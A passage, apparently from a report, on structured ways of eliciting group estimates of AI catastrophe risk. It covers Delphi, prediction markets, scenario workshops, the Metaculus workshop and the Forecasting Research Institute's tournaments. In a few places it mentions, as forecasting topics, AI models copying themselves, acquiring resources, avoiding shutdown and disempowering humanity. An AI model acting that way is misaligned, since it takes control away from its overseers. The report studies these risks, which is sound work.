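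Navajas and colleagues found a much larger gain, probably because reasons carry more information than numbers. But their questions also suited a short debate. Someone may remember the height of the Eiffel Tower, or know a building to compare it with, and the others can recognise a good comparison. A good argument that a catastrophe has a 4% chance is much harder to recognise.

### When people improve and the average gets worse

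Some of the apparent conflict comes from measuring two different things, the accuracy of the group's average and the accuracy of the people in it. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, connect them by applying the diversity prediction theorem before and after a discussion:

change in average individual error = change in group error + change in variance

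When people's estimates move closer together, the last term is negative, so the members' average error falls more than the group's error does, or rises less. In the earlier example, the truth is 25%, two experts say 30% and 40%, and a newcomer says 5%. After a discussion, they might say 30%, 34% and 29%.

| | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 217 | 217 | 0 |
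| After discussion | 41 | 5 | 36 |

Two of the three people are now closer to the truth and the third is no further from it, but the group's average has gone from exactly right to 6 points too high.

Pilgrim and Becker checked this against six published datasets, including those of Lorenz and of Becker, Brackbill and Centola. The spread of answers fell in 90% of 2,236 trials, each with one group answering one question. People who changed their answers were more likely to improve than to get worse. This was true even when the group's average got worse, except in networks with one central person, where people who changed their answers then did no better than chance.

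The most accurate people in the datasets benefited too. In theory, even a much better-informed person should give the group some weight. If an expert's errors have a variance of 100, and the group average's errors are independent of the expert's and have a variance of 400, the expert does best by giving their own answer 80% of the weight. This reduces the variance of their error from 100 to 80. In a company, the managers who attend will probably make better-informed decisions after listening to their staff, whether or not the discussion improves the group's estimate. The organiser should calculate the group's average both before and after the discussion.

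### How the protocols have scored

The Delphi method has the longest record. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright compared it with averaging the answers of people who never interact. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary group discussion in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. They found no consistent evidence that it outperforms other structured methods. They also warned that laboratory versions differ from real ones, for example in how much the panellists know and what feedback they receive.

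The workshops run by Burgman and colleagues followed the steps of the IDEA protocol, though without using that name. Average accuracy improved substantially after discussion in all six workshops. They had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, but the small effect of a second attempt in the other experiments suggests that discussion caused most of the improvement.

Hemming and colleagues' study of the Great Barrier Reef is closer to a mixed workshop, because it deliberately included people others had named as novices. When the researchers checked the estimates against the outcomes, a group's pooled estimate was almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. This is encouraging for a company that wants to include its staff, but the study did not compare mixed groups with groups made up only of specialists.

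A method that improves experts' best guesses may not improve their ranges. Andrew Speirs-Bridge, Fiona Fidler and colleagues tested the four-step question used in IDEA in *Reducing over-confidence in the interval judgements of experts* (2010). They asked epidemiologists and ecologists to predict quantities such as disease rates, and converted the answers to 80% ranges, which contained the true value about 68% of the time. The experts were still overconfident, though less so than in most earlier studies. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters were also overconfident when they gave a probability of 100%. They were right only about 70% of the time when they did so soon after a question opened, and about 90% of the time near its close.

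Cooke's method of weighting people by their test results is harder to evaluate, because weights chosen to fit a set of questions will look good on those questions. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each panel's test questions and scored the result on the rest. They repeated this with different splits of the questions. The weighted panel beat an equally weighted one in 26 of 33 studies, on a measure that combines accuracy with how narrow the panel's estimated ranges were. It won in 32 when they scored it on the questions used to set the weights.

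The combined measure doesn't show that, on the new questions, the weighted panels' ranges were much narrower but less well calibrated than those of the equally weighted panels. A company that needs a precise figure may prefer Cooke's weights, while one that mainly wants to avoid false certainty has good reason to weight everyone equally.

### Knowledge that only one person has

Discussion can improve an estimate only if people mention what they know, and in 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed that they often don't. They had groups of four students choose a candidate for student president from written descriptions. One candidate was the best when all the information was put together. When every student read all of it, most groups chose him. In other groups, each student read about only some of his good points and so got an unfavourable picture of him. The members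 of these groups still had all the information between them, but most of the groups chose someone else.

Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Widely known facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each of eight people at a workshop has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all eight know has a 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, chance of coming up, while a fact that only the head of customer support knows has a 30% chance. People also prefer to mention facts that support the view they already hold, so if the group's first impression is that the safeguards work, they will spend much of the discussion giving reasons why they do.

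This is probably the main obstacle to using staff knowledge, because the facts that only the head of customer support knows are the least likely to come up. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues list failing to look for unshared information as a known weakness of teams. Their own teams did well, but members had training in how to work together and weeks to share what they found. Most of what they shared was also public news that anyone could have looked up, unlike what customers told the support desk.

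A chart of everyone's first estimates helps if her private knowledge has made her estimate unusual, because the facilitator will ask about it. It doesn't help if she hasn't realised that the knowledge matters, perhaps because she has watched users get around safeguards for so long that she assumes everyone knows how easy it is.

If the group includes a second person from customer support, the chance that the fact comes up rises from 30% to 51%. It could rise much further if everyone writes down beforehand what they know that the others probably don't. The facilitator can then read out the lists before anyone defends an estimate.

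### Markets for employees' forecasts

Several companies have collected forecasts from their staff through prediction markets, in which employees trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, such as a product launching on time. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 60 cents, the market's estimate of the event's probability is roughly 60%. Employees who know something relevant can profit from it without having to speak up in front of their managers.

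Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, examined markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous company that produces basic materials. They found that the markets improved on the forecasts of the companies' own experts at all three, reducing the mean squared error by as much as 25%. The markets did better even though few people trade in them, the rewards are small, and staff may want a particular forecast to look good.

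The clearest flaw was optimism at Google, where *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new employees were more optimistic than others and that the bias was stronger on days when Google's share price rose. Employees who sat within a few feet of one another also traded alike. This is a reason for a workshop to invite staff from different teams and offices, since people who sit together may share the same errors. Optimism is harder to correct, because adding more employees won't average it out if they all share it.

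In the 2015 study, the markets' biases generally shrank over time. Experienced traders and those with better past results bet against the biases, while less skilled traders tended to leave. A workshop has no such process, since everyone estimates once and careless answers count as much as careful ones. The markets also covered questions like sales forecasts and launch times, the typical examples given in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015), and employees soon learned whether they had been right.

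A company could give its staff similar practice before asking them about rare harms. For a few months, they could forecast outcomes the company will soon learn, such as how many users will get around a safeguard next month. Their scores would show who tends to be too optimistic. However, someone who forecasts monthly figures well may still be poor at telling a 1% risk from a 5% one.

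## Case reports of workshops with mixed participants

Accounts of whole workshops mostly come from the people who ran them. The older accounts cover workshops on housing, the US Coast Guard and company strategy, whose organisers wanted plans more than probabilities. These accounts are still useful for seeing what happens when people of different rank work through scenarios together. Some more recent workshops on AI also collected estimates.

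### Citizens and officials in Denmark

In 1992 the Danish Board of Technology ran scenario workshops in four communities on how to make housing ecologically sustainable. Ida-Elisabeth Andersen, who worked for the Board, and Birgit Jæger describe them in *Scenario workshops and urban planning in Denmark*. The citizens, policy-makers, business people and experts each attended two workshops of 20 to 25 people. At the first, they met people with the same role from all four communities. At the second, people with different roles met in their own community, and the organisers gave them the reports from the first round.

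Meeting separately first should reduce deference, because citizens could work out their criticisms among themselves before they faced an engineer or an official, and could still question both later. A company could do the same by having support staff from several offices meet before joining the engineers and managers. But Andersen and Jæger do not report whether this order made citizens speak more freely. To find out, the Board would have had to start with the mixed meeting in some of the communities.

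Each scenario described a day in a family's life in 2010. In one, a Mr Hansen phones his kitchen on the way home and has the freezer pass a ready-made meal to the microwave. The scenarios differed in whether the local authority or the market drove the changes, and in whether people relied on technology or changed their habits. Participants criticised the scenarios, developed their own visions and then wrote action plans for energy, water and waste. They were not asked to judge which scenario was most probable.

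All four scenarios met Denmark's official targets for saving resources and avoiding pollution, so none of them showed the communities failing. This makes sense for people deciding what to build, but a risk workshop that made its estimates conditional on such a set would leave out the failures it was supposed to assess.

The workshops led to a national plan for urban ecology, presented in January 1993, and the environment ministry carried out part of it. Soon after the project, participants described it as an important learning exercise that had made local dialogue easier. Nobody monitored the long-term changes in the four communities. The Board had also chosen places with some good experience of urban ecology, so the same workshops might have gone worse in a less enthusiastic town.

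### Ranks in the Coast Guard

The US Coast Guard has run scenario exercises since 1998. It renamed the programme Project Evergreen in 2003, according to CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank. *Project Evergreen's Long-Range Strategic Planning* (Dufresne and Thomas, 2014) reports that hundreds of officers, enlisted personnel and civilian staff have taken part. Dufresne and Thomas both know the programme first-hand. Commander Joseph Dufresne was the project officer for its third cycle, and Charles Thomas is a founding partner of a scenario consultancy.

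They credit Evergreen with influencing several decisions, including the merger of the Coast Guard's marine safety and operations units and its planning for the Arctic. They also describe what went wrong. Strategies from the workshops were often "dead on arrival" because the offices that received them already had too much to do. The people best placed to solve a problem were often not in the workshop. The organisers eventually stopped asking participants for strategies and instead asked what the Coast Guard would need in each scenario, leaving the solutions to the people who would have to implement them.

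An AI company could divide the work in the same way. Staff from across the company could identify how a model might cause harm, and the engineers responsible for the safeguards could then decide what to do. Someone who controls a budget would still need to review the list of possible harms.

Peter Scoblic studied Evergreen qualitatively for his dissertation, *Learning from the Future* (2020). In a later report, *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, he concludes that the repeated exercises gave Coast Guard leaders a structure for thinking about the future and led them to think about it more. Even sceptics thought the exercises had value. But a research centre run by RAND concluded in 2020, in a passage CNAS quotes, that the Coast Guard's planning generally lacked obvious connections to any systematic foresight.

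Both findings could be right. If Evergreen works mainly by changing how participants think, and some of them later rise to senior posts, its influence would leave little trace in planning documents. The influence would also be hard to verify, because the Coast Guard may send people who already think ahead. A study would need to follow similar people who did not attend. Scoblic distinguishes foresight (examining several imagined futures) from forecasting, so his favourable conclusion does not imply that participants became better at estimating probabilities.

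One would expect junior people in a military service to defer, but Dufresne and Thomas do not say how enlisted participants fared in discussions with officers. More recently, the Coast Guard and RAND have used the service's scenarios in a turn-based strategy game called Paratus Futurum. In one scenario, AI is everywhere in media and workplaces and contributes to a mental health crisis that affects the Coast Guard's workforce. According to Proceedings of the MSSC, a Coast Guard journal, senior leaders played the game first, and courses for midgrade officers and senior enlisted leaders now include it. Playing with people of similar rank makes it easier to disagree, but senior leaders then don't hear what people of lower rank say.

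### When the chief executive takes part

Published accounts of scenario exercises tend to be success stories, but Hodgkinson and Wright (2002), in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*, described an exercise of their own that largely failed. The participants were nine senior managers, including the chief executive, at a company the researchers called Beta Co. Although the group was not mixed, the case shows what can happen when a powerful person finds the scenarios threatening.

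*Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, by Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, quotes interviews with a company's managers before a scenario exercise. The managers knew that new technology threatened their main product, but they disagreed widely about how soon. One expected the company to be gone in ten years if it did not change, while another thought complete change was 20 years away. They also doubted that they had the skills to move into other businesses. The scenarios then made it clear that new technology would eventually replace the product. None of the alternatives the managers came up with would work across the range of scenarios, so the company could only carry on as before.

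Hodgkinson and Wright explain the failure with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. When every option looks dangerous and people see no better one, they may put off the decision, pass responsibility to someone else or exaggerate the advantages of what they are already doing. Beta Co's managers did all three. The chief executive made matters worse because, according to O'Keefe and Wright in *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, she had a strong need for control and the exercise undermined her belief that she could shape the company's future.

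If the theory is right, a manager who thinks the company must release its next AI model to survive has a motive to believe that the danger is small or far off, and may sincerely give the risk a low probability. Staff who don't have to make the decision may feel less of this pressure, which is an argument for including them. But the evidence is thin. The researchers sorted the managers' remarks under headings taken from the theory, and the manager who said 20 years may simply have believed it.

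O'Keefe and Wright ran into a more open conflict in 2005 at a maker of electronic engine controls, which they call Alpha-a. The company planned to expand production from about 20,000 units a year to up to 100,000. In its investment prospectus, it forecast that it would control 87% of the world market for its specialised product. Most of the data in the prospectus came from the company's main customer, which kept changing its own forecast, from 5,000 units a month down to 2,700 by August.

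The facilitators interviewed six directors in private and circulated their comments without names. All but the chief executive thought the company's strategy was risky. Once everyone had read the comments, the chief executive and three of the doubters dropped out. The remaining two directors helped to build scenarios in which the expansion looked like a poor choice, but the chief executive's view did not change. By January 2006, two of the five doubters had left the company and two others had in effect been demoted.

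O'Keefe and Wright do not show that these directors suffered for what they said. The company was selling its most profitable division at the time, and some directors were already worried about their jobs. But an employee who heard the story might well give a safer answer next time. The researchers also acknowledge that the directors may have recognised one another's opinions even without names.

Managers who talk freely in a workshop may be unwilling to repeat their views outside it. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2025), Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a large US transport company whose senior managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but were clearly reluctant to present their visions formally. A risk workshop could have the same problem if participants expect to defend their estimates to the board.

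CBC Co., a whisky bottler, had a better experience. The facilitators brought in an outsider to challenge the managers' assumptions, and one manager said that this had "blown away my 10 years of previous experience". The managers realised that they were carrying risks for both their suppliers and customers. They paid for large stocks of bottles and labels, and rearranged production at short notice to fill late orders. The company later took over management of the supply chain for its whole group.

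With only two companies, nobody can tell whether the outsider made the difference, because the companies also differed in other ways. CBC's managers had reported no major worries beforehand and found an alternative that would work, while Beta Co's managers were already anxious and found none. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls success stories about scenario planning "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommends documenting failures. Failures help researchers think of explanations, but testing those explanations would require comparing similar companies.

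### Role-play and scenario-building on AI

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes the game Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019. Players sit around a table with cards and dice and play government leaders and company executives as AI becomes more powerful. Because they react to one another, they may face moves that someone writing a scenario alone would not have thought of. For example, a team playing the US government may have to respond to a secret Chinese project during a negotiation.

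Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, draw lessons from 43 games over four years. They stress that races to develop AI are destabilising, that international cooperation is crucial for avoiding catastrophe, and that companies' interests are hard to reconcile with those of their countries. These lessons come from the facilitators' observations rather than from players' estimates before and after a game.

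The share of the project's 43 games that ended in catastrophe is not an estimate of the real risk, because the designers wrote the rules and chose what the dice could do. If 30 of the games had ended that way, it would not follow that the real chance was 70%. Further games with the same rules would give a more precise figure for how often the game ends badly, but they would not test whether the rules resemble the world. Axios's statement that the project "validates growing alarm" that competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology is therefore too strong.

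The AI Futures Project, a research group, ran role-play exercises while writing its scenario *AI 2027*. Such exercises would be easy to turn into a small experiment by collecting risk estimates before and after, both from the players and from a similar group that spent the afternoon reading.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a more systematic method for its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI will speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries and regions will agree to restrict the most powerful models. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they assumed that the US and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI was speeding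 up AI research, which alone removes 128 combinations. They sorted the combinations they kept into about ten groups. Outside experts from several fields looked for blind spots.

The rule about relevance would cause problems in a workshop that estimates risks. The researchers left out a future in which anyone can download a powerful model but no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policy-makers. This choice is reasonable because they present their scenarios as an aid to planning, not as predictions. But an organiser who treated the scenarios as a complete list and asked for probabilities would probably get estimates of harm that are too high, because this future is missing. SaferAI has to deal with this problem directly because its workshops ask experts for probabilities.

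### Forecasting from one another's scenarios

*Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (Lifland and Griffin, 2024) describes a session in which participants wrote the scenarios themselves. Each person described, in five stages, what would happen between then and the arrival of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They then reviewed and revised their scenarios in groups of three. To guide the discussion, the organisers asked participants what their median date for superintelligence would be if they saw a colleague's scenario come true up to a given stage. They asked similar questions about the chance that AI would disempower humanity and the chance of a good future.

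The answers can show where two people disagree. Suppose a participant's median date is 2040. She would move it to 2039 if the first stage of a colleague's scenario came true, to 2032 after the second, and to 2031 after the third. Most of the change comes from the second stage, which might be that AI systems start doing most AI research. The two should focus on whether that will happen and how much difference it would make.

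A facilitator can also check her probabilities against each other. Suppose she puts the chance of disempowerment at 10% overall and at 25% if the first two stages come true, which she thinks is 20% likely. Then she should put it at 6.25% if they don't, because 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 6.25% = 10%. If she would still say 10% in that case, her overall figure should be 13%. When the numbers don't match, the facilitator should ask her which one she wants to change. Her estimates also depend on which parts of the story she is assuming.

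Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form said the workshop had been a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought the main benefit was getting people to do something they had wanted to do anyway. Participants who already want to write about superintelligence are unlikely to be representative of a company's staff, and a customer support manager might get more from the discussion than from writing five stages alone.

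Romeo Dean and a colleague later ran a modified version for members of a student AI safety group. They dropped the questions about how other people's scenarios would change participants' estimates, and thought this improved the session. They added forecasts of AI scores on seven benchmarks by 31 January 2025, but concluded that about three benchmarks would have been enough for the time available.

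The change that improved the workshop for participants also removed the only part that measured how scenarios affected their views. The benchmark questions did have the advantage that their answers would be known soon. An organiser could get both benefits by asking two or three conditional questions and two or three whose answers will be known within a year.

### The workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute

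A two-day workshop in 2023 came closer than the other exercises to combining scenarios, a mixed group, AI risks and probabilities. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, organised it with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in leading AI development. About 20 people took part, in teams that each included technical experts, policy experts and at least one of Metaculus's professional forecasters. The workshop was not a controlled trial, and the participants were not chosen to represent a company's staff.

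The organisers wrote four scenarios for the year 2030. In the first, society has agreed to stop AI at roughly the level of 2023. In the second, an international body controls the only superintelligent system. In the third, people hand over more and more decisions to AI until the human population is falling sharply, and in the fourth, humanity is extinct. The experts identified developments that would lead towards each scenario, and the organisers turned the most important ones into forecasting questions. Many of these were about how likely an event was with and without another event. The figures below are medians, and on average only five or six people answered each question.

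| Event | Condition | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents improve the software that runs them | The US stops AI models calling themselves through their APIs | 90% | 67% |
| AI agents improve the software that runs them | The US does this and also bans the open release of powerful models | 90% | 60% |
| The US limits computing power for AI training by 2025 | A "moderate AI catastrophe" comes first | 10% | 30% |
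| More than ten developers are at the frontier in 2030 | The US limits computing power for AI training | 51% | 68% |

(An API is the interface through which other software uses a model. Early AI agents such as Auto-GPT worked by calling a model again and again.)

Metaculus concluded that restricting APIs and the release of models could be among the most useful policies, but participants thought them unlikely. They gave API restrictions a 7% chance by 2027, and both policies together a 5% chance.

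Metaculus did not publish the calculation, but these numbers can be used to estimate the probability of self-improvement if the API rule comes alone. If the API rule has a 7% chance, and both policies together have a 5% chance, there is a 2% chance that the API rule comes alone. The probability of self-improvement in that case is (0.07 × 67% − 0.05 × 60%) / 0.02, or about 85%. By that calculation, the API rule would achieve very little by itself, and most of the reduction would come from the ban on releasing models. But the result is fragile, because it would fall to 76% if the chance of both policies were 4% instead of 5%. Medians also don't have to obey the rules of probability even when every participant's own answers do, so only the individual answers could show what participants thought about the API rule alone.

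Two conditional estimates can differ for reasons other than the policy being studied. A country that restricts APIs may have done so after a frightening incident, and it may have passed other safety laws at the same time. Participants who imagined such a country would be estimating the combined effect of all these things. To isolate the effect of the policy, organizers should ask participants to imagine two countries that differ only in that policy.

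The estimates of harm depended heavily on definitions. The median chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 was 2%, while the median chance of a "moderate" AI catastrophe by then was 80%. The second figure is misleading without its definition, which counted any disaster that led a head of state, or a senior minister or official, from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to make a public statement of concern.

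Participants gave the 2% estimate after working with two scenarios in which humanity was dying out or extinct by 2030. Imagining such outcomes can inflate estimates, but without figures from before the workshop, nobody can tell whether theirs rose or fell.

Metaculus published only pooled medians, so readers cannot tell how the forecasters' answers differed from the experts'. Separate figures might not have helped much, since a question with five or six answers may have had only one from a forecaster. The median also limits a lone forecaster's influence, because it ignores how far an extreme answer lies from the rest. Organisers who invite a few forecasters because they expect them to be more accurate should therefore report the forecasters' answers separately or put more forecasters on each team.

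One of the questions settled since the workshop is whether the open-source community would match GPT-4, then the leading model, by 2027. Participants gave this a 45% chance, and openly available models had done it by the end of 2024. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get, but a single question is far too little to judge the group's skill.

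Another question would be hard to score because the organisers didn't specify whether a rule revoked before the deadline would count. Participants gave a 15% chance that the US would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered companies to do so in October 2023, within months of the workshop, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If the organisers had settled such points in advance and recorded which type of participant gave each answer, they could now score the forecasters and the experts separately.

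## Forecasting tournaments and debates on AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which experts and superforecasters argued about threats to humanity, with prizes for persuading one another. It has since run a smaller debate on AI between two opposed camps, scored some of the tournament's forecasts and started a standing panel. These projects test two parts of a workshop, the mixed group and the questions about AI risk. None set out to include a company's ordinary staff, and most of the argument was about probabilities rather than scenarios.

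### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 studied long-run risks in general, and the rest specialised in biological, nuclear or climate risks. The two groups differed in outlook as well as knowledge. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe.

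Participants first made forecasts alone. In the second stage, they worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and in the third, these teams combined into mixed ones. The Danish housing workshops also had people talk within their own group before they met the others. In the fourth stage, each team could read another team's forecasts and reasons before its members settled on their final answers.

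The tournament's organisers wanted to reward arguments that made other people more accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring an argument by how much it improves its readers' Brier scores, where lower is better. If an argument moves a reader from 30% to 50% and the event happens, the reader's Brier score improves from 0.49 to 0.25, so the argument scores 0.24. If the event doesn't happen, the reader's score worsens from 0.09 to 0.25, so the argument scores −0.16. The argument's expected score is positive only if the true probability is above 40%. The tournament offered prizes for good written arguments, but nobody can yet check whether an argument about 2100 moved people in the right direction.

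Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the final medians. A "catastrophe" here means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
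| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that these gaps remained after four months of discussion, with neither side materially moving the other. Aumann's theorem implies that ideal reasoners with a common prior could not have ended up this far apart once they knew each other's estimates.

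Estimates also varied enormously within each group. Before any discussion, one superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone adds about 0.25 percentage points to the mean, roughly 2,500 times the group's final median. The lowest recorded answer was 0%, which would reduce a geometric mean of odds to zero. With estimates like these, the choice of average can affect the group's result more than the debate does.

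How the organisers asked for a number could matter just as much. In a separate survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. Superforecasters and AI experts are probably less easily swayed by the format, but a workshop that includes people who rarely use probabilities should try its questions in both forms.

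### Why nobody moved

Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. As evidence, they note that people who were very worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. However, someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s has no reason to make an extreme forecast for 2024. Karger and colleagues also found that the worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was, which a late expected date for dangerous AI can't explain.

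Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, thought the tournament had too many questions for participants to persuade each other effectively. There were 59, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length. In it, he says that many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He also didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he met only a small fraction of the participants, and the institute says that its experts included well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories.

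Other participants said that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everyone had been working on the tournament for months and had less energy for it. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Most of the discussion took place in written comments, and one participant doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. A workshop where people discuss a few questions face to face would avoid some of these problems.

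The two groups also disagreed less about what to do. The organisers asked everyone how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Staff at a company who disagree about whether a risk is 0.4% or 3% may likewise agree on the next precaution.

### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Nobody will know the answer to a question about 2100 in time to pay forecasters for being right, so the tournament used a substitute called reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic version. The organiser splits people with good track records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to work hard and answer honestly,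 your best strategy is to do the same, because two separate teams are most likely to agree on the truth.

Forecasters who are rewarded for giving matching answers could agree without doing careful work. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The forecasters will settle on the careful answer only if they know that at least one of them will do the work whatever the others do. The method therefore relies on forecasters with reputations to protect.

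Paying people to match the forecasts of a superforecaster panel did well in a randomised experiment with 1,284 people recruited online. They made ten forecasts about the end of the month, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win money for accuracy, another for coming close to the panel's forecasts, and a third by lottery. The first two groups' best estimates were about equally accurate, and both beat the third's. On a measure that used their full ranges, the group paid for accuracy did slightly better than the group paid for matching the panel. But the questions were about events less than four weeks away, and careful people will tend to find the good information that exists about such events.

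A second study tested whether forecasters would agree on questions that no event could settle. In the summer of 2020, two teams of a dozen top forecasters estimated how many American lives various pandemic policies would save. Without any contact, the teams ranked 13 policies in a similar order (rank correlation 0.83). They also forecast total US deaths from COVID-19, and underestimated them in both 2020 and 2021. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, compared with an actual total of just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the country had reported almost 317,000 by the end of September.

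Two independent teams can agree closely and still be badly wrong, presumably because they rely on the same news and models. Reciprocal scoring can even reward a shared error. If one team's median is 2% and the truth is 20%, a member of the other team who has worked out the right answer will earn more by saying 2%. In their plan for the tournament, Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

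Private knowledge creates a similar problem, because a forecaster who knows something the other team is unlikely to discover has a reason to leave it out of her forecast. Karger and colleagues' remedy is to use large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of finding a fact, a team of 50 has only a 0.5% chance of missing it. In the invented workshop, which has two teams of four, each team has a 66% chance of missing it. Reciprocal scoring would then give the head of customer support a reason to withhold what the organiser invited her to explain.

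In the tournament, people with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts (only five people). These are not necessarily the best estimates available. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so the scores may partly measure how well people knew their colleagues.

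### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the institute held a more concentrated debate on AI alone. It recruited 11 people who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely and 11 who were concerned about one. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the gap between the two groups should not be read as an estimate of how divided the whole field is.

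Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Camp | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
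| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned camp's five-point drop was partly due to outside events. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well, since each camp could accurately summarise the other's arguments. The median sceptic had already worked for 80 hours, so a longer meeting seems unlikely to have closed the gap.

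The participants also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, would find an AI model able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

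A question can strongly affect one person's risk estimate and still do little to reduce disagreement between two people. The institute illustrates a strong crux with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, the participant's estimate drops to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average 25%, because anyone who expects to become less worried should already be less worried. For the same reason, two people who agree on how likely the event is can't both expect it to narrow the gap between them. A facilitator looking for a useful crux should therefore choose an event whose probability the participants dispute.

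The camps were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30% for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned participants gave 40%. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. The question changed both the deadline and the definition of harm, so the results don't show which change narrowed the gap. The tournament's figures suggest that changing the definition alone has little effect. The AI experts' estimate for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for catastrophe by the same date was still more than five times as high.

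If timing matters most, much of the disagreement is about how fast the world can change. The sceptics started from the observation that change is usually slow, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned camp started from what had happened to large mammals after humans arrived. These different priors may be why the camps' views converged so little over eight weeks of discussion.

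The split also makes the forecasts hard to summarise in one number. If all 22 participants had finished at their own camp's median, the mean would be about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds would give 1.7%. The median would depend on who was invited, since one extra sceptic would make it 0.12% and one extra concerned participant would make it 20%.

### Scoring the near-term forecasts

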